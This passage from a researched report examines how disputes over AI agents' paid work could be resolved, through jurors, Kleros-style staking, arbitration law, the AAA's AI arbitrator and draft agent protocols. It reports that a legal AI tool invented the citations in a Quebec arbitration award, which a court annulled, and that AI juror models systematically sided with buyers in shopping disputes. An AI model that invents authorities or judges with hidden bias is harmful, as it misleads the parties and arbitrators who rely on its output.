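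These participants read about other people's cases and had no money at stake. If the result holds for real disputes, software that decides the dispute over the $400 job should let both sides respond and list the merges it counts as wrong. A deployer that disagrees could then point to a particular record.

### Which disputes over agents' work could go the same way

The systems differ most in what happens when the other side does nothing.

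| System | If the other side ignores the complaint | Who can make it pay or comply |
|---|---|---|
| eBay and PayPal | The buyer can ask the company to decide | The company, from the seller's account |
| EU site for online purchases | The complaint closes after 30 days | Nobody |
| British Columbia's tribunal | The tribunal generally assumes liability | A court |
| Utah's online court | The plaintiff can win by default | A court, for example from wages |
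| EU social media bodies | The user usually wins by default | The company itself, if it chooses |

Control of the money probably matters most. eBay and the EU site both received complaints about missing parcels, but only eBay could act when a seller didn't respond. But eBay sellers also had ratings and accounts to protect. For the $400 job, escrow provides the same control until someone releases the payment. There is no such control when an agent pays two cents for an answer and the seller already has the money. A complaint website for such purchases would probably fail as the EU site did, because a seller known only by a wallet address has even less to lose by ignoring complaints than a shop with a name.

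A marketplace can also require deployers to take part, for example by refunding the client if the deployer doesn't answer within a week, as Upwork does with freelancers. Software should cope with such a rule better than Utah's borrowers did, because a program can check for notices every hour and won't mistype a long web address. The notice still has to go to an address that the program watches. If filing is easy, a client's agent could submit thousands of weak complaints overnight and collect from every deployer that missed one, so the rule would need a filing fee or a bond.

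The social media dispute bodies show that parties required to take part should also have to hand over evidence. In the $400 job, the deployer holds the log of merges. If it refuses to produce the log, deciding for the client by default seems fair. Because the $400 is in escrow, that decision would be easier to enforce than most of the ones Meta received.

eBay also benefited from having the same few problems over and over. "Nothing arrived" is a standard claim for agents too, and the evidence is cheap. A parcel has a tracking number, and a delivered file can have a signed receipt and a hash. A program could settle most such disputes within seconds. It could also handle a client that won't pay for work that has passed an agreed test.

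Disputes over quality are harder to resolve. On eBay, a buyer who received the wrong coat could return it for a refund, so the seller got the coat back and eBay did not have to judge it closely. Returns do not work as well for an agent's work, because a client that returns a cleaned database can keep a copy. Someone therefore has to check whether the agent merged the right records.

That takes the kind of evidence the homeowner needed for his ceiling. Acceptance criteria agreed in advance can reduce the question to whether a sample contains a wrong merge, which is closer to asking whether a parcel arrived. If the brief just asks for a clean database, resolving the dispute still takes the kind of evidence the homeowner needed.

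Disputes over very small jobs need to be resolved almost entirely automatically. If clients had disputed 1% of the jobs between agents that ASPERN counted on Base, there would have been about 4,100 cases, nearly half of what British Columbia's tribunal receives in a year. The tribunal spends C$2,109 per dispute, while those jobs paid about $2.40 on average.

The client with the bad database has enough at stake to use a tribunal like British Columbia's, if it can name the deployer and the tribunal has jurisdiction over that deployer. It could ask for its $400 back and for part of its lost sales. But the tribunal's limit is C$5,000, so the client would have to give up most of the $30,000, and at the current pace it would wait about eight months for a decision.

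## Juries of users and of token holders

Disputes over quality are expensive to resolve because a person has to look at each one. Some marketplaces divide that work among many people. Shopping sites in China ask ordinary users to vote on disputes between buyers and sellers, and some blockchain projects pay strangers who hold their tokens to do the same.

### Volunteers on Taobao and Xianyu

Alibaba set up a jury for its marketplace Taobao in 2012. When a seller refuses a refund, the buyer can take the case to Taobao's staff or to a panel of other users. The jurors are unpaid volunteers who have used the site for at least a year, have good credit records and have passed an exam. They see both sides' evidence with the names removed, and they can't talk to the parties or to each other. The first side to reach a set number of votes wins, and that number was either 7 or 16 for most of the period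 that researchers have studied.

Taobao enforces the result by freezing the disputed payment or taking money from the seller's deposit. Liu and Weingast (2018) point out that Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, can hold the payment until the dispute ends, so a party that refuses to take part risks losing the money.

They give a total of 2.6 million disputes by March 2018. *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, by Kwan, Yang and Zhang, is the best study of the system and puts the total at 16 million cases by the end of that year. The larger figure includes cases that Taobao itself started, such as those over abusive reviews, and this may explain much of the gap.

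Kwan and colleagues examined 618,329 disputes between buyers and sellers from June 2016 to February 2018. The median case took 73 minutes with a 7-vote threshold and 22 hours with a 16-vote threshold, while Taobao's staff took three to four days. The most active 10% of jurors cast more than 90% of the votes, and the median vote came from someone who had already judged over 10,000 cases.

Sellers complained that most jurors were buyers and would side with other buyers. Kwan and colleagues compared the votes of buyers and sellers on the same case and found that sellers were about 4 percentage points more likely than buyers to vote for the seller. The gap was 23 points among jurors with no experience, but it nearly disappeared as jurors gained experience. They estimate that this bias changed the result in at most 2% of cases. Raising the threshold from 7 votes to 16 would barely help, because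 larger panels draw in more beginners. Sending close cases to experienced jurors would reduce the effect of the bias by 40% or more.

The study could not show whether the verdicts were correct, because nobody had an independent answer to compare them with. Parties appealed fewer than 100 of the cases, perhaps because they accepted the results or because a small purchase wasn't worth more of their time.

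Xianyu, Taobao's sister site for used goods, relies more heavily on juries. *Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market* (Lin, 2025) reports that Xianyu invites 17 users to vote within 24 hours, and a party needs nine votes to win. In 2018 these juries reportedly settled more than half of the site's disputes, thousands a day. Users have complained that some jurors vote without reading the evidence and that others lack the knowledge to judge it. However, the Hangzhou Internet Court has repeatedly held that the platform's jurors need only the knowledge of ordinary people, and in 2019 a court in Huazhou followed a Xianyu jury's decision because it reflected the habits of online traders.

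### Kleros and jurors with money at stake

Kleros, a blockchain system launched in 2018, uses money to keep jurors honest because they are anonymous and have no credit record to protect. Anyone can become a juror by staking (locking up) the project's token, PNK, in a court for a particular type of dispute. A program then draws jurors at random, and a larger stake gives a better chance of selection. The jurors vote in secret, and the option with the most votes wins. Jurors who voted with the winning side share the fees and the stakes that the others lose, according to *Accord* (2026), a proposal for a rival system. Each appeal doubles the jury and adds one, so a panel of 3 becomes 7, then 15, then 31.

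These rules reward jurors for agreeing with each other, and nobody checks whether they are right. Suppose a juror earns a fee f for voting with the majority and loses a stake s otherwise. Let q be the juror's estimate of the chance that the majority will vote for the truth. Leaving aside the share of other jurors' stakes, an honest vote earns on average

qf − (1 − q)s,

and a dishonest vote earns

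(1 − q)f − qs.

The difference is (2q − 1)(f + s), so an honest vote pays more only if q is above one half. Raising the fee or the stake makes more money depend on each vote but doesn't change that threshold.

Suppose jurors in the $400 data-cleaning job earn a $10 fee for voting with the majority and lose a $20 stake for voting against it. A juror who finds the wrong merges and thinks there is a 90% chance that the majority will find them too expects to gain $7 by voting for the client and lose $17 by voting for the deployer. If the juror suspects that the others will just open the file, see that it is tidy and approve it, it might put that chance at 30%. Voting for the client would then lose $11 on average and voting for the deployer would gain $1, so the juror would have a financial reason to hide the errors it found.

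The argument for this design is that strangers who can't communicate will find it easiest to agree on the truth, making it what game theorists call a focal point, or Schelling point. This seems right when a deadline passed and nothing arrived. It is less convincing when the truth takes hours to find, because the obvious choice may then be whatever answer seems right at a first glance through the file. For a juror who values their time at $20 an hour, an expected gain of $7 covers 21 minutes of reading.

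*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* argues that jurors who are paid the same amount however they vote might as well toss a coin. Taobao's jurors earn the same experience points however they vote, yet they clearly don't vote at random. In a quarter of the cases that Kwan and colleagues studied, the seller got at most an eighth of the votes. Under the 7-vote rule, coin tosses would produce a result that lopsided against the seller less than 4% of the time. Volunteers who care about the site may not need the threat of a fine.

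### Buying a verdict

Someone who holds a large share of the tokens can try to capture a jury. If a person controls 25% of the stake in a court and each seat is drawn separately, their chance of winning a majority is about 16% on a panel of 3, 7% on a panel of 7 and 2% on a panel of 15. Appeals to larger panels therefore help, provided the honest side can afford them. Systems without a random draw are more exposed. *Accord* cites UMA, where token holders vote in proportion to their holdings. In March 2025, one actor with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million bet on the prediction market Polymarket.

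A deployer can sometimes bribe a jury without paying anything. With the same $10 fee and $20 stake, it could promise $31 to any juror who votes for it and ends up in the minority. A juror who takes the offer gets $10 if the deployer wins and $11 if it loses (the $31 less the stake). An honest juror gets $10 if the client wins and loses $20 otherwise. Taking the bribe is better either way, and if everyone takes it, the deployer wins and owes no bribes. To make the promise believable, the deployer needs to have $93 for three jurors or $961 for 31, and the larger sum is a deterrent on a $400 job.

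Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026) also warn in *Decentralised Justice* that wealthier people often dominate juror pools, and that a few of them could coordinate their votes in a small specialized court. A court for data-cleaning disputes would probably be small.

### What Kleros has decided

Kleros has handled disputes over escrow, freelance contracts, content moderation and which tokens belong on a list, as well as disputes within blockchain organizations. Simple cases take days or weeks. Its caseload is tiny compared with Taobao's. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) says that Kleros had "allegedly" settled more than a thousand disputes. A similar system, Aragon Court, had settled fewer than 50 when *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) surveyed the field. Kleros (2025) reported the hundredth case on a test version of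 its new release that September. Figures on how many decisions the parties appealed, or how many appeals succeeded, are harder to find. As of 2020, nobody had measured how often Kleros's jurors were wrong, and nobody appears to have done so since.

One Kleros decision has reached a state court, as part of an ordinary arbitration award. A lease in Mexico required an arbitrator to send any dispute to Kleros and put the jurors' decision into the award. Three jurors decided the landlord's case in November 2020, and a Mexican court enforced the award on May 28, 2021. Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox* notes that the operative part of the award does not mention Kleros. In a comment on the article, Abeer Sharma says the losing side does not seem to have fought enforcement, so the case doesn't show how a court would treat an objection to the jurors or their incentives. Wolters Kluwer's *Decentralised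 Justice and the New York Convention* favors a version of this arrangement in which the arbitrator first checks that the procedure was fair.

### AI jurors

A panel of AI models could read every message and file in a case within minutes. Its accuracy depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If three jurors are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability

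0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%.

If the three jurors are copies of one model and always err together, the majority is right 90% of the time, no more often than a single juror. If their errors are perfectly correlated in half of the cases and independent in the rest, the majority is right 93.6% of the time.

A test on real disputes suggests that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them to a jury improves it only slightly. In *CyberJurors*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 cases from an unnamed shopping platform, each decided by 17 human jurors. They built an AI jury on one small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, giving each juror a different persona and letting the jurors discuss the case for up to three rounds. A single AI juror matched the human verdict in 67.3% of cases. A jury of 17 matched it in 70.2%, using about 17 times as much computing.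 Seventeen jurors of the same accuracy whose errors were independent would have matched it in about 93%.

Shared errors explain only part of that shortfall. Some cases are hard for any reader, and some human verdicts could have gone either way. But in disputes that the humans had decided by 11 votes to 6, the AI jurors' first-round verdict was right only 37% of the time. This is worse than a coin toss, which suggests that they share a bias. Adding guidelines drawn from past verdicts brought the full system's accuracy to 72.9% on new cases.

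Using models from different companies should help, but they can also err in the same direction. The best single model, Gemini 3 Pro, matched 63.5% of the verdicts. Sellers won 62.6% of all the cases, so always siding with the seller would have done about as well. Assuming sellers won the same share of the test cases, the published scores imply the following for four models.

| Model | Matched the jury when the buyer won | Matched the jury when the seller won |
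|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 90% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% | 46% |

All four were much too ready to believe the buyer, so a majority vote among them would probably keep the bias. Grok 4 showed little of it, though it was less accurate overall. These models are now old, and newer ones may judge better. If the same bias affected disputes over agents' work, deployers with good work would suffer. Parties that want an AI panel could first test it on cases with known answers and count how often its members are wrong on the same case. Nobody seems to have published such a count for a live service that judges agents' jobs.

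AI could also weaken Kleros-type human juries. Jurors earn money by agreeing with the majority, so a juror who suspects that the others are asking a popular chatbot does best to ask the same chatbot and copy its answer. A panel of 31 jurors who all did this would be only as accurate as the chatbot.

### Which disputes to give to a crowd

Juries work best when an ordinary person can see the answer in the evidence, such as when an article is 900 words long and the brief asked for 2,000, or when an agent emailed a client's customers without being asked. They also suit questions of custom, such as whether a logo is a fair attempt at the brief, because the answer depends partly on the views of experienced users. Kyriakides and colleagues likewise find incentive-driven juries more plausible for factual disputes than for disputes that turn on competing values.

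Jurors need help when a dispute requires expertise. Alibaba's health-cost sharing scheme Xianghubao, which closed in 2022, gave jurors an investigator's written opinion and a description of the disputed illness, and required at least 1,000 votes. For the $400 job, an expert could check 100 merges and explain the doubtful ones to the jury. But if the parties are already paying an expert to do that, they may as well let the expert decide the dispute.

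A jury can't rule on a defect that nobody has noticed yet. Liu's *You Be the Judge* describes Taobao's seed market, where Alipay held payments for at most 15 days but a buyer of rose seeds needed months to learn what would grow. Counterfeits flooded the market and it collapsed. A client that discovers wrong merges only when customers leave is in much the same position.

Confidentiality is the biggest obstacle to using a jury in the $400 case. Jurors would need customers' names and addresses to tell whether two records belong to the same person, so those details could not be removed. Taobao sends cases that depend on sensitive information to its own staff. A client with 50,000 customer records would need a similar reviewer, one who is bound to keep the records secret and whom the client can identify if they leak.

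## Arbitration by people and by AI systems

A client that doesn't want strangers reading its customer records can take the $400 dispute to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision both sides agree in advance to accept. The client knows who the arbitrator is and can ask the arbitrator to promise to keep the records secret. If the deployer loses and won't pay, a court can turn the arbitrator's decision, called an award, into a judgment.

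### What makes an award binding

An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' consent. For the $400 job, the parties would usually give it through an arbitration clause in the platform's rules or the deployer's terms, which binds the client in the same way as the rest of a contract made by software. Without a clause, the client can still propose arbitration after a dispute begins, but a deployer that already has the money has little reason to agree.

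In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes written arbitration agreements in commercial contracts enforceable. If one side sues anyway, the other can ask the court to send the dispute to arbitration. After the arbitrator issues an award, the winner has a year to ask a court to confirm it. The loser has three months to ask a court to overturn it, but only for fraud, clear bias, serious misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or an arbitrator exceeding the powers the parties granted. The law professor David Horton points out in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning.

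An arbitrator who ruled for the deployer after glancing at the tidy file would be wrong, but the client would probably be bound by the decision. If the arbitrator had refused to look at the client's list of wrong merges, the client might get the award overturned.

Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in about 170 countries must generally enforce arbitration awards made in the other countries. A court can refuse if the arbitration agreement was invalid, the loser had no proper notice or no chance to present its case, the procedure was not the one the parties agreed on, or enforcement would violate the country's public policy. No treaty on ordinary court judgments has comparable reach, so a client whose deployer lives abroad is often better off with an award than with a judgment.

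Under either law, the client still has to identify the deployer behind an anonymous wallet.

### What it costs to arbitrate $400

Ordinary commercial arbitration is too expensive for this dispute. In recent years, the American Arbitration Association has charged a business more than $900 to file a claim of less than $75,000, and roughly another $800 if the case reaches a hearing. The arbitrator's hourly pay is extra. JAMS, the association's main US rival, has charged about $2,000 to open a case between two parties.

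The arbitrator can order the loser to repay these fees, but the client must first pay more than twice what it hopes to recover. If the client has an 80% chance of winning and would not be repaid, a $925 filing fee is worth paying only for claims above about $1,150, even before counting the arbitrator's pay. The client's $30,000 in lost sales could justify these costs if the contract lets it claim them.

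Arbitration fees are lower for consumers, who pay a little over $200 to file while the business pays the rest, which can easily exceed $1,500. A deployer facing that bill may refund $400 even if the complaint is weak. But the client in the $400 job has 50,000 customer records, so it is almost certainly a business and doesn't qualify for the consumer fees.

### Who picks the arbitrator

Domain-name disputes gave researchers an early chance to see whether the choice of decision-maker affects results. Since 1999, a trademark owner who wants someone else's web address has been able to choose which of several approved providers hears the complaint. The providers compete for complainants' business. Either side can still go to court, so the decisions are not true arbitration awards.

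The Canadian law professor Michael Geist examined more than 3,000 of these decisions in *Fair.com?* (2001). Complainants won about 82% of cases at the World Intellectual Property Organization and 83% at the National Arbitration Forum, which together handled over 90% of the caseload. They won 63% at eResolution, a smaller provider that closed later that year. Complainants won 83% of cases decided by a single panelist, whom the provider picked, but 60% of those decided by three panelists, whom the parties helped to choose.

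Critics replied that many owners of disputed addresses never respond. Complainants win these cases easily, and a single panelist usually decides them because nobody asks for three. This probably explains part of the gap. If owners failed to respond in half of the single-panelist cases and complainants won 95% of those, complainants would have won 71% of the contested cases, still 11 percentage points more than in cases with three panelists. But owners with strong cases may also be more willing to pay for a larger panel, so Geist's figures can't show how much of the remaining gap was due to bias.

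*After the Revolution* (2015), by David Horton and Andrea Cann Chandrasekher, analyzed 4,839 US consumer cases at the American Arbitration Association and found that companies that frequently arbitrated did particularly well. Arbitrators may favor companies that could hire them again, but these companies also know the rules better and may settle the claims they expect to lose.

Better evidence comes from disputes between investors and brokerage firms, where both sides receive the same randomly generated list of arbitrators and strike out names. Egan, Matvos and Seru could see these lists, so they could compare the arbitrators the parties chose with those they passed over. They report in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018) that industry-friendly arbitrators were about 40% more likely to be chosen. Firms know the arbitrators' records, while most investors do not.

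Arbitrators also earn money only when the parties select them, which gives all of them a reason to favor the better-informed side. Egan and colleagues estimate from a model that choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award to investors by about $60,000. About 40% of that increase comes from removing the bias shared by the whole pool of arbitrators, which even a well-informed investor cannot avoid.

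A deployer that sells 10,000 cleaning jobs a year is in the brokerage firm's position, while the client may hire an agent only once. If the deployer's terms name an AI model as arbitrator, the deployer can first run a thousand mock disputes through several models and pick the one that sides with contractors most often. A large client that writes its own terms could likewise pick a model that sides with clients, and would have many to choose from if models favor buyers as readily as they did when judging shopping disputes.

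Courts will stop only the worst cases of companies choosing biased arbitrators. In *Hooters v. Phillips* (1999), a US appeals court refused to enforce a restaurant chain's arbitration agreement with an employee, partly because the company controlled the whole list of arbitrators. A deployer that chose an AI arbitrator slightly biased in its favor would be much harder to catch.

A platform that picks the arbitrator has no direct stake in who wins a $400 dispute, but it may fear losing one side's business more than the other's. The National Arbitration Forum handled large numbers of consumer debt cases, most of them brought by creditors. It stopped taking them in July 2009, days after Minnesota's attorney general sued over its ties to the debt-collection industry. A marketplace could reduce the risk of bias by letting an outside body draw arbitrators at random and by publishing how each has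 ruled, so that a one-time client knows as much about them as a frequent deployer does.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Arbitration would be cheaper if software did most of the arbitrator's reading and drafting. On November 3, 2025, the American Arbitration Association opened an AI arbitrator to construction disputes that involve two parties and need no live hearing. The association had trained the system on its own construction awards and on examples that experts had labeled, according to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

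Despite the name, a human arbitrator makes the award. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the steps:

1. Both sides agree to use the system. If either refuses, the case goes through ordinary arbitration.
2. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
3. The AI summarizes these, and the parties correct any mistakes.
4. The AI writes an overview of the case with a timeline and the key issues. The parties can comment on it for the human arbitrator.
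5. The AI summarizes and analyzes the key issues. The human arbitrator edits the summaries and gives feedback on the analyses.
6. The AI drafts an award. The human arbitrator revises it as needed and issues it.

The parties never see the AI's analyses or its draft award. In a dispute over merged records, if the summary left out the client's list of errors, the client could correct it. But if the AI then reasoned that a 3% error rate is normal for this kind of work, the client would have to rely on the human arbitrator to question that reasoning.

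The association claims cost savings of 35% to 45% and decisions 20% to 25% sooner, and its website attributes figures like these to "early results". But the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) reported the same percentages in March 2026 and noted that the system had not yet issued an award, so the figures seem to have begun as estimates. The association has also said that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a much larger reduction in time of 40% to 50%.

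Current use of the system is unclear. In January, the association's head, Bridget McCormack, said that requests to use it had flooded in, according to a newspaper report quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026). Quinn Emanuel attributes the lack of awards partly to the need for both sides to agree, and a party that expects to lose may prefer a slower process. The American Arbitration Association promised in *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026) to expand the system beyond construction later in the year. In mid-2026 its website still listed only construction cases and gave no number of awards.

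The $400 job would suit the format because the evidence consists of two files and a log, but the price is the obstacle. If an ordinary documents-only case cost the parties $3,000, they would still pay $1,650 after a 45% saving.

The association also offers a simulator that predicts how an arbitrator might decide a case before anyone files it. The prediction isn't binding, but a client and deployer might settle if they both saw a prediction that the merges would count as a breach. A deployer with many disputes could also use such a tool to find out which arguments work best.

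A new California law on AI in legal work may restrict the system's use there. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Carolino, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, 2026). It forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, or to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties (CalMatters, *SB 574*, 2026).

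The American Arbitration Association opposed California Senate Bill 574 unless the legislature amended it. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded from an early version that California-based cases could not use the AI arbitrator. A later version also barred arbitrators from giving AI any task that could influence a decision, but the legislature dropped that clause. The association can therefore argue that a person who revises and signs an AI's draft has not delegated anything. A losing party will probably reply that analyzing the key issues is part of deciding a case.

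### An award that rested on invented cases

A Canadian court annulled an arbitration award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* over the arbitrator's use of AI. An association of care providers had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority on behalf of one of its members. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim in August 2025 because it had missed a 90-day deadline in the contract.

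The legal authorities he had added to support this did not exist. They included a scholarly article and three court decisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*. The only real authorities in the award were those the parties had cited.

On April 22, 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to appoint a new arbitrator. It intervened because the parties had chosen Jeanniot to decide, and he had handed part of that job to software. An error of law alone would not have been enough. The invented cases were central to his reasoning, so checking them might have led him to a different result. The court accepted the false citations as sufficient evidence that he had used AI and did not require expert testimony.

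Jeanniot told the trade publication Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, the AI added false support to a decision he had already made. But a judge could not tell from the award that he had made the decision before using the AI, and an arbitrator's written reasons are the main evidence that the arbitrator did the work.

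The court allowed for minor uses of AI and said that not every false citation would justify annulment. Courts elsewhere may require a losing party to show more. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the Quebec rule closely resembles the New York Convention's exception for procedures that depart from the parties' agreement, and that most courts applying the exception require a substantial defect or an effect on the result. In England, the loser must show "substantial injustice", according to Mayer Brown. A party that fails to spot its opponent's fake authorities during the case may also lose the right to complain about them later. In the United States, Horton doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award.

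The only US court case to challenge an arbitrator's use of AI ended without a ruling on the issue. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer of the video game company Valve accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case and of combining claims without consent. According to Bloomberg Government, a federal court in California dismissed his petition in December 2025 because the case raised no federal question and involved less than the $75,000 that federal courts require in disputes between citizens of different states.

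Two US parties in a dispute over $400, or even $30,000, would normally have to ask a state court to confirm or overturn the arbitration award, so state judges may end up deciding how much AI an arbitrator in a small case can use.

### Awards with no human arbitrator

Suppose the client and the deployer agree that an AI model will decide any dispute without human review. The model orders the deployer to refund the $400, and the deployer refuses. No court appears to have ruled on whether the model's decision would count as an enforceable award.

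The best argument for enforcement is that the parties chose the AI arbitrator. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, notes that the Federal Arbitration Act essentially requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. *ARIHQ* gives this argument some support. Jeanniot's fault was to depart from the parties' agreement that he would decide, whereas using an AI arbitrator that both sides had chosen would follow their agreement. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* argues on this basis that parties can entrust even the whole decision to an AI, and that a court would then have very little room to annul it.

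Schmitz thinks that enforcement under the act is questionable if no human approves the decision. The act does not define arbitration, but Supreme Court precedents describe it as a process before a neutral third party, and a program that is not a legal person may not qualify. French law is clearer. Mayer Brown cites an article of the civil procedure code that allows only natural persons to be arbitrators. Under the New York Convention, a court could also refuse to enforce an AI-only decision if it thought such decisions violated its country's public policy.

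Bias would also be harder to police. A human arbitrator can disclose a friendship or a past job with the deployer. An AI arbitrator's developer may have a contract with the deployer, or the arbitrator may run on the same model as the agent that merged the records, in which case it could make the same mistake as the agent about which customers are duplicates.

Wolters Kluwer goes further and argues that AI is inherently incapable of genuine discretion. That argument is a weak basis for a general rule. In the $400 dispute, the arbitrator would mostly be checking whether pairs of records belong to the same person, and it is reasonable to let parties who want that done cheaply choose software. The argument is stronger when an arbitrator must decide what is fair.

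California's new law doesn't clearly settle whether a contract can name an AI as arbitrator. The law forbids an arbitrator to delegate, but if the contract itself names an AI, no human arbitrator has delegated anything. A court might still conclude that the legislature assumed every arbitrator would be human. Horton warns that a state's categorical ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which limits how far states can interfere with arbitration.

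For now, a client that expects to need a court should insist on a human arbitrator who reviews the evidence and signs the award. Parties that want a fully automated decision could instead agree in their contract to accept it, as a buyer and seller can agree to accept an appraiser's price. A court could enforce that promise without deciding whether the AI was an arbitrator, but the client would lose the protection of the New York Convention and have to bring an ordinary contract claim.

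Escrow makes the question less urgent for small jobs. If the program holding the $400 follows the AI's decision, the client gets its refund without going to court. The deployer would have to sue to get the money back, which would cost more than $400. The client would still need a court to collect an award for its $30,000 in lost sales.

### Proving what the agents agreed

To have a court enforce an award, a party must first prove that both sides agreed to arbitrate. If two agents made the deal, the evidence may be a web page that the deployer has since changed. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for recording terms, addresses this problem. The American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger launched it on June 24, 2026.

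The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how a client's agent checks the deployer's terms before committing to a job. The agent retrieves the terms and computes their hash, which serves as a fingerprint. If this matches the fingerprint the deployer quoted, the agent can go ahead, and the fingerprint becomes part of the payment record. Each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the deployer later produces a version without the arbitration clause, anyone can compute its fingerprint and see that it doesn't match the one in the payment record.

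The agreement's hash proves which text the parties attached to the payment. The association acknowledges that the hash does not make the agreement enforceable, and the two sides may still disagree about the agent's authority. The hash is also useless if neither side kept the text, because nobody can reconstruct the text from it.

The fingerprint also does not show whether the work was good. It helps in a dispute over quality only if the terms include the brief. A client that wants to be able to prove it asked for a log of every merge should include that request in the terms before the agents compute the hash.

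Level 4 of the Legal Context Protocol, an optional part of the standard, covers disputes. A deployer can publish a file that names a method of resolving disputes, a jurisdiction and a contact, and includes a fingerprint of the arbitration clause. An arbitration provider can publish a catalog of its services so that agents can assemble a clause automatically. The parties choose the method. For frequent, low-value purchases, the standard suggests checking the work around the time of payment, because resolving a dispute afterward costs too much.

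The deployer usually writes the terms, so it would usually choose the arbitration provider. A client's agent can read the clause before paying, but it can't tell from the text how often that provider rules for deployers. The association also has an interest, since it sells arbitration, although the standard is free and open to its competitors.

### Agents that flag disputes and agents that file them

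The Legal Context Protocol leaves the handling of disputes to others. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), an Internet-Draft from the company SwarmSync.AI, proposes rules for handling them, but covers only dealings between US businesses.

Before using an agent, each business signs a document that accepts arbitration and names the governing law, the fees and the pool of arbitrators. If the client's agent later notices wrong merges, it can send a flag, but the flag has no legal effect. Only the client, or someone it has authorized, can file the dispute and pay the fee. Stone's reason is that the businesses, not their agents, are the parties to the contract.

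Having a person review an agent's flags before the agent can file a complaint would keep a faulty agent from filing thousands overnight, but that review makes little sense for a job worth a few dollars. The dispute window for a $400 job is just 72 hours, after which silence counts as approval, while Upwork gives clients 14 days.

Software settles questions that it can check from signed records, such as whether someone altered the log or the agent exceeded its instructions. Arbitrators decide disputes over quality. For the $400 job, the rules would be:

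| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Filing fee | $40, which the client gets back if it wins |
| First decision | An AI panel, within four hours |
| Appeal | Within 12 hours, for a $60 fee |
| Appeal decision | Five new arbitrators, four of whom must agree |

Jobs worth more than $1,000 go to human arbitrators. In Stone's example, a client's agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, instead of Portland, Oregon, because the order did not name the state. The panel returns $175 to the client, but the client forfeits half of its $25 filing fee because it didn't fully win.

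A $40 fee is far more affordable than $900, but it may not deter false complaints. If a complaint about the $400 job costs the client $20 to prepare, challenging good work is profitable on average unless the panel is right at least 86% of the time. A 17-member AI jury agreed with human jurors on shopping disputes about 70% of the time. If the panel were right that often, a false complaint would gain the client $72 on average. If the panel treats a failed claim as a reasonable attempt and returns half the fee, it must be right about 90% of the time to keep false complaints from being profitable.

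The draft is unclear about work that passes an inadequate test. Software is supposed to settle the dispute if a delivery passes every automatic check in the order. But Stone also has arbitrators decide complaints that work is unfit for its purpose even though it meets the formal requirements. The cleaned file could fit both descriptions, so the client's refund might depend on which rule applies.

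SwarmSync would also choose the pool. Drawing at random from its list prevents either party from picking a favorite, but doesn't correct any bias in the list itself. Stone acknowledges that one operator could dominate the pool and defers a decentralized alternative to a later version. Stone also leaves open whether courts would enforce the signed agreement, and advises businesses to get a legal opinion in each jurisdiction where they use the agreement.

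In *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, an Internet-Draft that expired in April 2026, Kotecha (2025) proposed that agents file claims, submit evidence and answer complaints themselves. Kotecha calls the resulting awards legally binding but leaves enforcement to each jurisdiction. The draft's sample award comes from two AI judges and one human, so the AI judges could outvote the human.

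## What marketplaces and payment companies owe the client

An arbitrator can order a refund, but a deployer that has spent the money or disappeared won't pay it. The client may then turn to the marketplace that listed the agent, or to the bank and card network that carried the payment. For a $400 job, the bank is often more useful.

### What the platforms' terms promise

Marketplaces promise very little about the work itself. In an undated clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of CLIENT ACKNOWLEDGEMENTS Clause in Contracts*, Upwork makes "no representations as to the quality, security, or legality" of freelancers' work. Its trial terms for users who connect their own AI agents similarly make the user liable for everything the agent does, according to the *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms.

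Upwork also limits what a client can recover from it to $2,500 or the fees it retained over the previous six months, whichever is less, according to ConductAtlas. If Upwork had kept $40 from the cleaning job and the client had bought nothing else, it could owe at most $40. Once Upwork has processed a payment to a freelancer, the client has no general right to a refund.

Business software vendors commonly cap their liability at what the customer paid over the past year and exclude lost sales. On those terms, the client could recover its $400 but none of the $30,000. When a vendor's marketplace lists other companies' agents, the client's contract is usually with the company that provides the agent.

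Crypto-based marketplaces tend to promise even less. AgenticAiHome's *Terms of Service* (2026) states, "We don't guarantee work quality, delivery times, or agent reliability." The site charges a 1% fee, or $4 on the $400 job, and calls itself a protocol rather than a middleman. AgentMarket, another small site, tells users it may expand its terms on disputes and refunds as the product matures.

### What US law adds

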